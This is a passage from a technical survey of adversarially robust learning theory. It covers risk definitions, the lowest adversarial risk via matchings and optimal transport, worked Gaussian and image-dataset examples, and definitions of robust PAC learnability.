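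The 2019 paper shows that monotone conjunctions become learnable from polynomially many examples if the adversary can flip only about log k bits and flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. Short conjunctions are satisfied often enough for the learner to identify them exactly, and long ones are so hard to satisfy that the adversary can rarely reach a string that satisfies them. Gourdeau and colleagues extended the polynomial bound to decision lists in which each test involves a fixed number of bits. A decision list applies simple tests in order and answers at the first one that succeeds.

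*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) studies learners that can also ask whether their hypothesis agrees with the truth everywhere near a training point. Gourdeau's thesis shows that if these queries cover the adversary's whole budget, the learner can minimise the error-region risk on its sample and obtain guarantees for every distribution. If the query radius is any smaller, distribution-free learning remains impossible for a wide variety of classes. Asking for the labels of individual nearby points does not remove the exponential dependence for conjunctions under the uniform distribution.

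### When the original label is the right target

The error-region risk fits the word "error" most naturally, since it counts only inputs that h gets wrong, and the true labelling function always scores 0. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody recommend it as the default for that reason. But it requires a true label for every input the adversary can produce, and some of those inputs may be meaningless. Gourdeau gives the example of a feature recorded twice. If an adversary alters one copy, the correct label is hard to determine, and it is perhaps unfair to expect the classifier to find it. She and her colleagues chose this risk, but they suspected that asking a classifier to be correct on a whole ball "is asking for too much".

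The prediction-change risk can be estimated without labels, so it is convenient for measuring stability. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes comparing h(y) with h(x) as a common way to define an adversarial example. The prediction-change risk fails as a learning target on its own, because a constant classifier never changes its prediction and so has zero risk.

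The standard risk needs only the labels in the sample, and it still makes sense when labels are noisy and no function t exists. But when t does exist, the standard risk can penalise it. If t is the parity of some set of bits, an adversary can always change the true label by flipping one of them, so t has standard risk 1, while under the uniform distribution either constant classifier has standard risk 1/2. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that even in a fairly simple setting, low standard risk can come at the expense of ordinary accuracy.

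The standard risk is therefore a sensible target under either of two conditions. The first is that R preserves the truth, meaning that for almost every x, every point in N(x) has the same true label as x. For a ball of radius γ, this means that an input drawn from P has probability 0 of lying within γ of an input with the other true label. The exponential bounds above then cannot apply, because the error-region risk equals the standard risk and so needs the same sample sizes. The existence of a classifier with standard risk 0 does not guarantee this condition. Suppose P draws 1 and 5 with equal probability, the truth is "+1 from 5 up" and the budget is 1. The classifier "+1 from 3 up" has standard risk 0, but it mislabels 4, which the adversary can reach from 5, so its error-region risk is 1/2.

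The second condition concerns what the label describes. If y is a corrupted reading of x, and the learner must recover the label of x, then c is the correct label whatever y looks like. For example, a spam message padded with harmless words is still spam, even if an honest sender might have written the same text.

For images, the first condition depends on the data as well as the budget. Gourdeau judges that it generally holds for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in which boats and dogs look very different, but not always for the handwritten digits of MNIST, where a few strokes would turn some digits into an 8. One could restrict the neighbourhood of each input x to inputs with the same true label. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly proposes a robustness requirement that adapts to the distance between the classes around each input. If the relation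 depends on the true labels, however, the learner does not know it in advance, whereas Cullina and colleagues assume that the learner knows R.

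## The lowest adversarial risk any classifier can have

On the five-example line at budget 1, the adversary can reach input 3 from both 2 and 4, so every classifier has a risk of at least 1/5. When there are only two labels, collisions of this kind determine the lowest possible adversarial risk exactly. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest adversarial risk among all measurable classifiers. Its risk depends only on P and R, and no learner can achieve a lower one, regardless of its hypothesis class or how much data it has.

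### Conflicts and matchings

Two examples with opposite labels conflict if their neighbourhoods share an input. A classifier gives that input only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two examples. A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no example appears in more than one pair, so failures in different pairs are on different examples. If P gives probability 1/n to each of n labelled examples and the largest matching has M pairs, every classifier therefore has adversarial risk at least M/n.

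Some classifier also achieves M/n. Take any set of examples without conflicts, and let h answer +1 on every input in the neighbourhood of a +1 example from the set, and −1 everywhere else. This h handles the whole set. So the best classifier gives up as few examples as possible, subject to leaving no conflict among the rest. By König's theorem, a result in graph theory, that smallest number equals M whenever every conflict joins a member of one group to a member of another, as it does here with the groups −1 and +1. Hence

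lowest adversarial risk = M/n.

On the five-example line, 1 and 2 have the label −1, and 4, 5 and 8 have the label +1. Two examples with opposite labels conflict at budget γ if they are at most 2γ apart.

| Budget | Conflicting pairs | A largest matching | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 2–5 | 1–4, 2–5 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 2–5, 2–8 | 1–4, 2–5 | 2/5 |

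At budget 2 there are four conflicts, but giving up points 1 and 2 removes them all. The classifier that always outputs +1 gives up those two points. The lowest risk stays at 2/5 for every larger budget, because that classifier fails only on the rarer label.

A search determines which examples to give up. It starts from every −1 example that the matching leaves out. From each −1 example, it moves to every conflicting +1 example, and from each +1 example, it moves back to the −1 example matched with it. When the search finds nothing new, the best classifier handles the −1 examples the search reached and the +1 examples it did not. At budget 1, the matching leaves out example 1, which has no conflicts, so the search stops immediately. The classifier handles 1, 4, 5 and 8 and gives up 2. This procedure gives up exactly one example from each matched pair and no others. If the search reached an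 unmatched +1 example, the path to it would show how to make the matching larger.

König's theorem needs the two groups, so the formula fails for three or more labels. Suppose three equally likely examples have different labels and their neighbourhoods all share one input. The largest matching has one pair, so the formula gives a risk of 1/3. But h can give the shared input only one label, so it fails on at least two of the three examples and its risk is at least 2/3.

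### From matchings to optimal transport

When P is continuous, single examples have probability zero, and counting pairs is no longer possible. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, replace the matching by a coupling. Assume for now that the two labels are equally likely, and let P₋ and P₊ be the distributions of the inputs with label −1 and +1. A coupling of P₋ and P₊ is a joint distribution for a pair (x, x′) in which x on its own has distribution P₋ and x′ on its own has distribution P₊. One can picture it as a plan for carrying a heap of sand with the shape of P₋ to a new place where it has the shape of P₊. Carrying a grain from x to x′ costs

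c(x, x′) = 0 if N(x) and N(x′) share an input, and 1 if they are disjoint.

The optimal transport cost C is the infimum of the expected cost E[c(x, x′)] over all couplings. The theorem is that

C = 1 − 2 · inf over h of L_P(h, R),

so the lowest adversarial risk is (1 − C)/2.

Half of the proof takes a few lines. Fix a classifier h and a coupling. For every pair (x, x′),

1(h handles (x, −1)) + 1(h handles (x′, +1)) ≤ 1 + c(x, x′),

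because h can handle both examples only if their neighbourhoods are disjoint. Now take expectations under the coupling. Since the labels are equally likely, the left side becomes 2(1 − L_P(h, R)), and rearranging gives

L_P(h, R) ≥ (1 − E[c(x, x′)]) / 2.

Any coupling at all therefore gives a valid lower bound on the risk of every classifier, and the best coupling gives (1 − C)/2.

The other half shows that some classifier reaches this bound. By Kantorovich duality, a standard theorem about optimal transport, C is also the supremum of E[g(x)] − E[f(x′)] over all pairs of functions with g(x) − f(x′) ≤ c(x, x′). For this cost, we need only consider functions with values 0 and 1. Let g be 1 on the −1 inputs that the classifier should handle, and let f be 0 on the +1 inputs that it should handle. The constraint then rules out exactly the choices that contain a conflict, and for a choice without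 conflicts we can build h as in the finite case. E[g(x)] − E[f(x′)] is the probability of handling a −1 example plus the probability of handling a +1 example, minus 1, which equals 1 − 2L_P(h, R). Bhagoji and colleagues find the right 0-1 functions by following chains of conflicts from the pairs that an optimal coupling joins at cost 1, much as in the search above.

Their theorem also guarantees that some measurable classifier attains the minimum if three conditions hold. The inputs must form a Polish space, which is a complete separable metric space such as Euclidean space. Every N(x) must be closed and non-empty. N must also be upper hemicontinuous, meaning that if N(x) lies inside an open set, then so do the neighbourhoods of all inputs close enough to x. Closed balls in Euclidean space meet all three conditions.

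When N(x) contains only x, the cost is 0 if x = x′ and 1 otherwise. C is then the total variation distance between P₋ and P₊, a standard measure of how well one can tell two distributions apart, and (1 − C)/2 is the ordinary Bayes risk. If P consists of m equally likely examples of each label, an optimal coupling can pair them one to one. Then C = 1 − M/m and the lowest risk is M/(2m), which agrees with the matching formula.

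*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof for the case where a distance defines N(x). Its cost is 1 when x and x′ are more than 2γ apart and 0 otherwise. In Euclidean space this is the same cost, because two points at most 2γ apart have a midpoint that the adversary can reach from both. The two costs can differ in spaces without midpoints. For example, on the integers with γ = 1/2, neighbouring integers are exactly 2γ apart, but the adversary cannot move any input. The paper also shows that the lowest risk is 1/2, no better than guessing, if and only if some coupling joins almost every −1 input to a +1 input at most 2γ away.

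### Unequal classes and a game

In 2022, Pydi and Jog extended the theorem to labels with different probabilities, using unbalanced optimal transport. A transport plan now moves all the probability mass of the rarer label onto an equal amount of mass from the more common label, which can be any part of that label's mass. If the rarer label has probability q, the lowest adversarial risk is q minus the lowest cost of such a plan. On the five-example line, q is 2/5. At budget 1, the mass at 2 can move to 4 at zero cost, but moving the mass at 1 costs 1/5 wherever it goes, so the lowest risk is 2/5 − 1/5 = 1/5. At budget 2, both moves have zero cost, so the lowest risk is 2/5.

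The same paper treats classification as a zero-sum game, in which the classifier loses whatever the adversary gains. If the adversary moves first, it chooses distorted versions of P₋ and P₊, moving no mass further than γ, and the classifier then picks the best h for the distorted pair. The classifier's error is the ordinary Bayes risk of that pair, so the adversary chooses the distortion that maximises this risk.

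Pydi and Jog prove that the classifier does no better by moving second than by moving first, both in Euclidean space and in Polish spaces with a midpoint property. The highest Bayes risk that the adversary can force by moving first equals the lowest adversarial risk. They also show that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, which is a classifier and a distorted pair such that neither side gains by changing only its own choice.

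So an adversary that knows P can do its full damage without seeing h. On the line with a budget of 1, it only has to move both 2 and 4 to 3, whatever label h assigns to that point.

### Two Gaussians

The equilibrium is easy to find for two normal distributions. Suppose the labels are equally likely, and inputs are normally distributed with mean 2 for label +1, mean −2 for label −1, and standard deviation 1 for both. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Without an adversary, the best classifier answers +1 when x > 0, and its risk is Q(2) ≈ 0.023.

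At budget 1 the same classifier gets a +1 example right under attack only if x > 1, so its adversarial risk is Q(1) ≈ 0.159. No classifier does better, because the adversary can subtract 1 from every +1 input and add 1 to every −1 input. The altered inputs have means 1 and −1, and the Bayes risk for telling them apart is Q(1). The corresponding coupling pairs each −1 input x with the +1 input x + 2 as far as the two densities allow. It can pair about 0.317 of the mass at zero transport cost, so the total transport cost is 0.683, which gives the same risk, (1 − 0.683)/2 ≈ 0.159.

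| Budget | Lowest adversarial risk | Risk of "+1 when x > 0" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.841 |

At budget 2 the adversary can make the two distributions coincide, so no classifier does better than guessing. At larger budgets the threshold at 0 is worse than guessing, and a constant classifier is best. Pydi and Jog stress that the optimal classifier changes suddenly from a threshold to a constant, even though the lowest risk varies smoothly with the budget.

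They also derive a bound that is easier to compute from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass has to travel on average and not just whether it has to travel more than 2γ. The lowest risk is at least (1 − (W/2γ)²)/2, where W is the version of the distance that averages squared lengths. Here W is 4, so the bound is zero or negative for budgets up to 2 and gives no information. At budget 2.5 it gives 0.18, when the true value is 0.5. Pydi and Jog say such bounds are often too loose to use in practice.

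In the example above, the adversary does not change the best classifier until budget 2, but this depends on the equal standard deviations. Suppose instead that both means are 0, and the standard deviation is 3 for +1 and 1 for −1. The best classifier then answers +1 outside an interval from −t to t. By a formula from the same paper, t is about 1.57 with no adversary and about 2.24 at budget 0.5. At that budget, moving the boundary from 1.57 to 2.24 reduces the adversarial risk from 0.40 to 0.36, but it raises the natural risk from 0.26 to 0.28. The wider interval reduces adversarial risk because the adversary can push nearby examples of either label across the boundary, and the −1 examples, which the wider interval protects, are more densely packed there.

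### Gaussians in many dimensions

Bhagoji and colleagues solve the problem for Gaussians in any dimension. The labels are equally likely, the means are μ and −μ, and both classes have the covariance matrix Σ. The adversary may add any vector in γB, where B is a closed convex set that is symmetric about the origin and contains a small ball around it. This covers the usual pixel budgets, but not the spammer who can add words and never delete them, because that set of changes is not symmetric. The lowest adversarial risk is Q(α), where

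α = min over z in γB of √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)).

As in one dimension, the adversary subtracts a fixed vector z from every +1 input and adds it to every −1 input. This leaves two Gaussians with means μ − z and −(μ − z), whose Bayes risk is Q of half the distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. The adversary chooses z to make that distance as short as possible. On the other side, a linear classifier with weights w and no offset has adversarial risk

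Q( (w·μ − γ·max over b in B of w·b) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

By convex duality, some w makes the expression in brackets equal to α. The two bounds are therefore equal, so a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers.

If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to γ and the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, the best z moves each coordinate of the mean toward 0 by γ, or all the way to 0 if it is closer than that. Suppose μ is 2 in one coordinate and 0.3 in each of 100 others, and γ is 0.5. With no adversary, the best classifier weights each coordinate by its mean, and its risk is about 0.0002 because μ has length √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.6. The adversary can reduce the 100 smaller means to 0 and the larger one to 1.5, so the lowest adversarial risk is Q(1.5) ≈ 0.067. The classifier that attains this risk uses only the coordinate with mean 2.

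This robustness raises the natural risk to Q(2) ≈ 0.023, more than a hundred times the minimum. The classifier with the lowest natural risk does far worse against the adversary. For a +1 input, its weighted sum averages 13, and the adversary can lower that sum by 0.5 × (2 + 30) = 16. The classifier's adversarial risk is about 0.80, compared with 0.5 for always giving the same answer.

The weak coordinates in this example are useful only when there is no adversary. Bhagoji and colleagues trace such non-robust features to a mismatch between the shape of B and the shape of the data. If B is the ellipsoid defined by Σ, the shapes match, and the same classifier is optimal at every budget below the one that makes the classes coincide. Bhagoji and colleagues also use the formula to calculate exactly how the loss falls as the number of Gaussian training examples grows.

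### When a best classifier exists

In the cases so far, we could either write down an optimal classifier or use the transport theorem's conditions to guarantee that one exists. In general, an infimum need not be attained. For example, 1/x² gets arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. Natural risk does have a minimum, because we can build a Bayes classifier point by point, giving each input its more probable label. Awasthi and colleagues explain that this construction fails with an adversary, because the label at y affects every example whose neighbourhood contains y. A sequence of classifiers could approach the lowest risk while their labels alternate on an ever finer scale and never converge.

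A restricted class may have no minimiser. Let half the probability be on the input 0 with label −1, and spread the other half evenly over the interval from 2 to 3 with label +1. Let the budget be 1, and let the class consist of the threshold classifiers that assign +1 when x ≥ a. For a = 1 + t with 0 < t < 1, the adversary cannot cause an error on the input 0 and can do so only on +1 inputs below 2 + t, so the risk is t/2. The infimum is therefore 0. But at t = 0 the classifier assigns +1 to the input 1, which the adversary can reach from 0, and the risk jumps to 1/2. The classifier that assigns +1 when x > 1 has risk 0, but it is not in the class.

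Awasthi and colleagues prove that a minimiser exists among all measurable classifiers when N(x) is a ball in Euclidean space, for any norm, provided that at least one of the two labels has a probability density. (The original 2021 version of the paper lacked the density condition.) They take a sequence of classifiers whose risks approach the infimum and, for one label, choose a subsequence whose regions of fooled examples converge except on a set of volume zero. If there is a density, that set has probability zero, so it doesn't affect the risk. The limiting classifier labels an input +1 if infinitely many classifiers in the subsequence do, and it has the lowest risk.

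The density condition makes that proof work, but existence does not depend on it. The transport theorem has no such condition, and a short argument covers unequal classes as well. Write A for the set of inputs that a classifier labels +1 and F(A) for its adversarial risk. For any two sets A and B,

F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) ≤ F(A) + F(B).

This holds because the adversary can move x into A ∪ B exactly when it can move x into A or into B, and it can move x into A ∩ B only if it can move x into each. Pydi and Jog prove the corresponding inequality for balls. Since F(A ∩ B) is at least the infimum, the excess of F(A ∪ B) over the infimum is at most the sum of the excesses of F(A) and F(B).

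1. Choose sets A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, whose risks exceed the infimum by at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.
2. The union of all the sets from A_j onward then exceeds the infimum by at most 2/2^j. The step from finite unions to the infinite one cannot raise the risk above this bound, because an input from which the adversary can reach the infinite union already allows it to reach one of the finite ones.
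3. As j grows, these unions shrink to the set of inputs that belong to infinitely many of the A_j. By the same reasoning with the labels swapped, the risk of this set exceeds the infimum by at most 2/2^j for every j, so it equals the infimum.

The argument requires only that the sets of fooled examples have probabilities. It doesn't depend on balls or densities, so it also applies to adversaries that scale the coordinates or rotate the input, two cases that Awasthi and colleagues left open.

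They also show that one can choose a minimiser in which every input labelled +1 lies in some ball of radius γ labelled entirely +1. A thin spike or small island of +1 labels that contains no such ball cannot help the classifier label any +1 example correctly under attack, but the adversary may be able to move a −1 example into it. Relabelling it as −1 therefore never raises the risk. One can also choose a minimiser whose −1 region has the corresponding property, but it may be a different minimiser, since an adversarial Bayes classifier need not be unique.

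García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim prove that Borel measurable robust classifiers exist for more than two labels in each of three versions of the problem. As a corollary, they show that a Borel minimiser exists for two labels. Earlier proofs for two labels had used the larger collection of universally measurable sets.

### Bounds for image collections

We have no formula for P for real images, but the matching formula applies to any finite collection of them. In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest risk for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, and marked a conflict between any two images that had different labels and were at most 2γ apart. They then used a standard assignment algorithm to find the largest matching.

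They compared the result with neural networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means they were trained on images already altered by an attack. The attack changes the pixels step by step in the direction that increases the network's loss, moving back into the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. The networks correctly classified 99.9% of unaltered images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% from CIFAR-10.

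For budgets in Euclidean distance, the networks' loss was above the minimum on all three collections, and the gap widened as the budget grew, most of all for CIFAR-10. The true gap may be larger, because a stronger attack might have fooled the networks more often. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. (Turning 14 black pixels white is a change of length √14 ≈ 3.7.) Yet CIFAR-10 was the easiest of the three by the conflict measure, since the adversary needed a much larger budget there to reduce the best classifier to guessing.

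The bounds give little information when the budget limits the change to each pixel. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the lowest risk was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, half the range from black to white. With that budget, the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the lowest risk is 1/2. For CIFAR-10, the lowest risk became positive only above 0.2, while the defences of the time worked against budgets up to 0.1. These results are from 2019 and describe that year's networks, but better training methods do not change the minimum for a given set of images and budget.

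Pydi and Jog ran similar calculations for classes 3 and 5, adding SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The lowest risk for CIFAR-10 stayed at 0 up to a budget of 40/255 (about 0.16) per pixel. They then replaced each image with a Gaussian distribution centred on it, to imitate the common practice of adding noise to training images. With a standard deviation equal to half the mean distance between images of the two classes, the lower bound for CIFAR-10 at Euclidean budget 3 rose from 0 to 0.25. They conclude that no algorithm trained with this noise can have a lower adversarial error rate. But the bound applies to test inputs drawn from the noisy distributions, so a classifier trained on noisy images and tested against the adversary on clean ones could still do better.

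### From a sample to the population

All these figures are the lowest risks for particular finite sets of images, and a classifier can do well on a finite set by memorising it. The lowest risk for the population that the images come from may be higher. Let h be an adversarial Bayes classifier for the population. The lowest risk on a sample is at most the risk of h on that sample, which on average equals the population minimum. So the sample minimum is, on average, at or below the population minimum, and its average never decreases as the sample grows.

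A positive value on a sample therefore carries over to the population almost unchanged. Suppose the 4,000 images are independent draws from a population in which the two classes are equally likely. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its mean. Here it implies that the risk of h on the sample exceeds its population risk by more than 0.02 with probability at most 5%. If the matching gives a lowest risk of 0.10 on the sample, we can be 95% confident that every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.08 on the population.

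A lowest risk of 0 on a sample is no evidence that a robust classifier exists. Suppose the two classes are equally likely, the inputs of both are drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, and the budget is 0. No classifier then has risk below 1/2, because the input carries no information about the label. But the inputs in a sample are all different with probability 1, so some classifier labels them all correctly, and the lowest risk on the sample is 0 at every sample size. Pydi and Jog similarly note that, for images, the lowest risk for the true distribution may well be positive at budgets where the computed bound is still 0, since it is unreasonable to expect a classifier to be perfectly robust against very strong perturbations.

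## Learnability as closeness to the best risk in the class

More data cannot bring a classifier's adversarial risk below the lowest possible for P and R, and a learner that has to choose from H also cannot go below the lowest adversarial risk in H. We therefore judge how well the learner has used its data by how close its risk is to the lowest in H.

### Three parts of the risk

Write ĥ for the classifier that the learner returns, L\* for the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier, which the matching and transport formulas give, and L_H for the infimum of the risk over H. Then

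L_P(ĥ, R) = L\* + (L_H − L\*) + (L_P(ĥ, R) − L_H).

The first part depends only on P and R. The second is the extra risk from restricting the choice to H, and a richer class can lower it. Learnability concerns only the third, the excess adversarial risk, which is the only part that depends on the training sample.

For the two Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations 3 (class +1) and 1 (class −1), the best classifier at budget 0.5 answers +1 outside an interval and has risk 0.36. If H contains only the thresholds "+1 when x > a", the best of these has a ≈ 2.24 and risk 0.43. A learner that picks a = 1.5 has risk 0.45. Of this, 0.36 is unavoidable for any classifier, 0.07 comes from restricting H to thresholds, and 0.02 comes from not picking the best threshold. More data can remove the 0.02. Adding the interval classifiers to H would remove the 0.07, but the learner would then have more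 hypotheses to choose from, so the error from not picking the best one could grow.

The older theory has the same split. *Resilient Linear Classification* (2017), a paper about attacks on training data, calls the second part the approximation error and the third the estimation error. It assumes noise-free labels and a class that contains the true classifier, so only the estimation error remains. With an evasion adversary, other error can remain even under those assumptions, because examples with opposite labels can have overlapping neighbourhoods, as on the five-example line.

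The phrase "adversarial excess risk" has several meanings in the literature. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* it is the gap to the lowest natural risk, which is 0.26 for the two Gaussians, so the threshold at 1.5 has an excess of about 0.20 by that measure and 0.02 by ours. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, train neural networks but compare them with the best function in a larger collection that also includes smooth functions outside the network class. Their bound therefore has to cover an approximation error as well, and it shrinks slowly. For inputs with k coordinates and a target of smoothness α, it falls roughly like n^(−α/(2k+3α)). With k = 10 and α = 1, halving it takes about 8 million times as much data. (This bound is for losses that change gradually with the classifier's score,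 unlike the 0-1 loss.)

### One sample size for every distribution

A class H is learnable against R if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every n ≥ m(ε, δ) and every distribution P,

Pr[ L_P(ĥ, R) − L_H ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability here is over training samples of n independent examples from P. The risk inside the brackets is also a probability, over the test example.

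The number m(ε, δ) may depend on H and R, but it must be fixed before P is chosen. If it could depend on P, many more classes would count as learnable. Suppose there is no adversary, the inputs are the positive integers and H contains all classifiers. For any single P, a learner that memorises the most frequent label of each input has excess risk that tends to zero as n grows. But for any n, we can spread P evenly over 2n inputs and fix each input's label by a coin toss. The sample then misses at least half of the inputs, and the learner can only guess the labels of those it misses, so on average its risk is at least 1/4. The lowest risk in H is 0, so no sample size works for every P.

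Cullina and colleagues first write the benchmark as the risk of h\*, the argmin of the adversarial risk over H, but use an infimum in their formal definition of learnability. The infimum is safer because h\* may not exist. The class of thresholds in the earlier example has no minimiser, but a learner can still come within ε of the infimum by putting the threshold slightly above 1. The empirical adversarial risk always has a minimiser in H, because on a training sample of n points it can only be a multiple of 1/n between 0 and 1.

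Very different classifiers can reach the benchmark risk. On the five-example line at budget 2, "+1 from 5 up" and "always +1" both have the lowest possible risk, 2/5, while the thresholds at 3 and 4, which lie between them, have risk 3/5. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) defines two adversarial Bayes classifiers as "equivalent up to degeneracy" if every classifier whose +1 region contains the intersection of their +1 regions and lies inside the union is also optimal. The two optimal classifiers on the line are not equivalent in this sense, so a learner that compromises on a threshold of 3 or 4 does worse than one that picks either of them.

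### Which learners the definition allows

The definition above allows any learner, as does the definition in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019). Cullina and colleagues instead require the learner to be adversarial ERM, which returns a member of H with the lowest adversarial risk on the training sample. They call H learnable if adversarial ERM meets the target.

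A class that is learnable in the 2018 sense is also learnable in the 2019 sense, since adversarial ERM is one of the permitted learners. The converse holds when there is no adversary, because ordinary ERM succeeds whenever any learner can. But Montasser and colleagues show that it fails with an adversary, by constructing a class of VC dimension 1 that adversarial ERM cannot learn but another learner can. A class that fails the 2018 definition may therefore still be learnable by a different learner, unless it also fails the 2019 definition, which rules out every learner.

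Another small difference is that Montasser and colleagues let the learner depend on ε and δ, whereas Hanneke and Shaeiri require a single learner for all values. The same classes are learnable either way, because a single learner given n examples can find the largest j ≤ n for which n examples are enough to reach ε = δ = 1/j, and then run the learner built for that target.

A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any classifier. A learner that returns majority votes of three halfspaces is improper for the class of halfspaces, because such a vote usually has a bent boundary. An improper learner's excess is still measured against the best member of H, so it can be negative, unlike a proper learner's. In the Gaussian example, an improper learner that finds the best interval has an excess of 0.36 − 0.43 = −0.07.

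In the agnostic setting the guarantee must hold for every P, while in the realizable setting it only has to hold when L_H = 0. The first two parts of the risk are then zero, and the learner must bring the whole adversarial risk down to ε. Assuming L_H = 0 is much stronger than assuming ordinary realizability. For example, the five-example line is realizable for thresholds without an adversary, but not at budget 1. However, Montasser and colleagues show how to turn a realizable learner into an agnostic one, so the two settings have the same learnable classes when any learner is permitted.

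Their 2019 definition of realizable requires a member of H with risk exactly zero, while Hanneke and Shaeiri require only that the infimum of the risk over H be zero. This makes little difference to the learner. If the infimum is zero, then for any η > 0 some member of H has risk below η, and the probability that it fails on at least one of n sampled examples is at most nη. Since η can be arbitrarily small, the probability that some member of H, which may depend on the sample, fails on none of the examples is 1.

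### What the learner knows

As in ordinary PAC learning, the learner knows H and has a clean sample from P, but does not know P or the lowest risk in H. It also knows R, but not which replacement the adversary will pick. The definition does not limit computing time, so the learner may search through N(x) for every training example, even when N(x) is infinite. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* makes part of this assumption explicit by giving the learner an oracle, a procedure that performs adversarial ERM on any sample.

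The learner must know R. Let the input 0 have label −1 and the input 2 have label +1, each with probability 1/2, and let H be the thresholds on the integers. Consider two versions of R, both of which let the adversary leave every input alone. The first also lets it move 0 to 1, and the second also lets it move 2 to 1. The classifier "+1 from 2 up" has risk 0 under the first version, and "+1 from 1 up" has risk 0 under the second. The training sample is the same under both, so whatever label the learner gives to 1, its risk is at least 1/2 under one of them.

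A learner that does not know which case it faces could prepare for both moves, but the best risk against the larger relation that allows both is 1/2. In tolerant learning, a variant that Hanneke and Shaeiri describe, the adversary uses R, but the learner only has to come close to the lowest risk in H under a larger relation, such as balls with a slightly larger radius. Other work, which the bagging paper cites, gives the learner access to an attack procedure instead of a description of R.

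### Learnable does not mean safe

Let H contain all classifiers on an infinite set of inputs, and let the adversary present any input, so that N(x) is the whole input space for every x. H has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable without an adversary. Montasser and colleagues use this case to show that learning against an adversary does not require a finite VC dimension.

A classifier that uses both labels now fails on every example, because the adversary can always find an input to which it gives the wrong label. Each of the two constant classifiers fails only on examples with the label it never predicts, so the lowest risk is q, the probability of the rarer label.

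The learner only has to find out which label is more common. Montasser and colleagues write that a single example is enough. That is right in the realizable setting, where one label has probability 1. In the agnostic setting with q = 0.4, a single example points to the wrong constant 40% of the time, and the excess is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose the learner instead takes the majority label of n examples. If 1 − 2q is at most ε, either constant will do. Otherwise, by Hoeffding's inequality, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−nε²/2), so

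n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε²

examples are enough. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 that is about 3,700, however complicated the inputs are.

The resulting classifier ignores its input. If 30% of medical scans show an abnormality, it reports no abnormality on any scan, and its adversarial risk is 0.3. If the two labels are equally common, either constant classifier has a risk of 1/2 and an excess of 0, even without training data. Because H contains every classifier here, the second part of the risk is zero. Almost all of the risk is in the first part, which no learner can reduce.

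### When the adversary gets stronger

Enlarging R never lowers the best risk in H, but it can raise or lower a classifier's excess over that best risk. For example, the constant classifier for the scans has an excess of 0 when the adversary is unrestricted. With no adversary, its risk is still 0.3, but the best risk in H may be 0, in which case its excess is 0.3.

A stronger adversary can make learning easier by ruling out hypotheses. Suppose H is the class of halfspaces on scans of 10,000 pixels, and the adversary can set 9,000 of the pixels to any real values but cannot change the rest. A halfspace with a nonzero weight on any of those 9,000 pixels fails on every example, so the learner only has to consider halfspaces that use the other 1,000. Cullina and colleagues measure the change with the adversarial VC dimension, the largest number of labelled examples on which H produces every pattern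 of adversarial errors. Here it is 1,001, compared with 10,001 when there is no adversary. But the best risk may be much higher. If the 1,000 pixels that the adversary cannot change carry no information about the label, no classifier does better than a constant one.

The same paper has an example in which the adversary makes learning harder. The inputs are lists of k integers, and for each list z, H contains the classifier h_z that answers +1 at z and −1 everywhere else. H has VC dimension 1. Let the adversary change every entry by up to 1. Let x_i be the list with −1 in position i and 1 in every other position, and let P draw x_1 to x_k with equal probability, always with the label −1. If all entries of z are 0 or 1, the adversary can move x_i to z exactly when entry i of z is 0. For any subset of the k inputs, we can therefore choose z so that h_z fails on exactly that subset, and the adversarial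 VC dimension is at least k.

After k/2 training examples, adversarial ERM may return the h_z whose z is 1 at each position i where x_i was in the sample and 0 elsewhere. This classifier is correct against the adversary on every sampled input but fails on at least half of the k inputs. Without the adversary, every such h_z would have risk 0 on the same distribution.

The difficulty here comes from requiring the learner to return a member of H. Under any P, every h_z fails on all the +1 examples, because the adversary can always present some list other than z. The classifier that always outputs −1 fails only on those examples, so no member of H has a lower risk. This classifier is not in H, but an improper learner can return it without seeing any data.

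## Minimising adversarial risk on the training sample

Adversarial ERM returns a classifier ĥ in H with the lowest adversarial risk on the training sample S. This risk, written L_S(h, R) for a classifier h, is the share of the n training examples for which the adversary can find a nearby input that h misclassifies. Finding ĥ may take an impractical amount of computing time.

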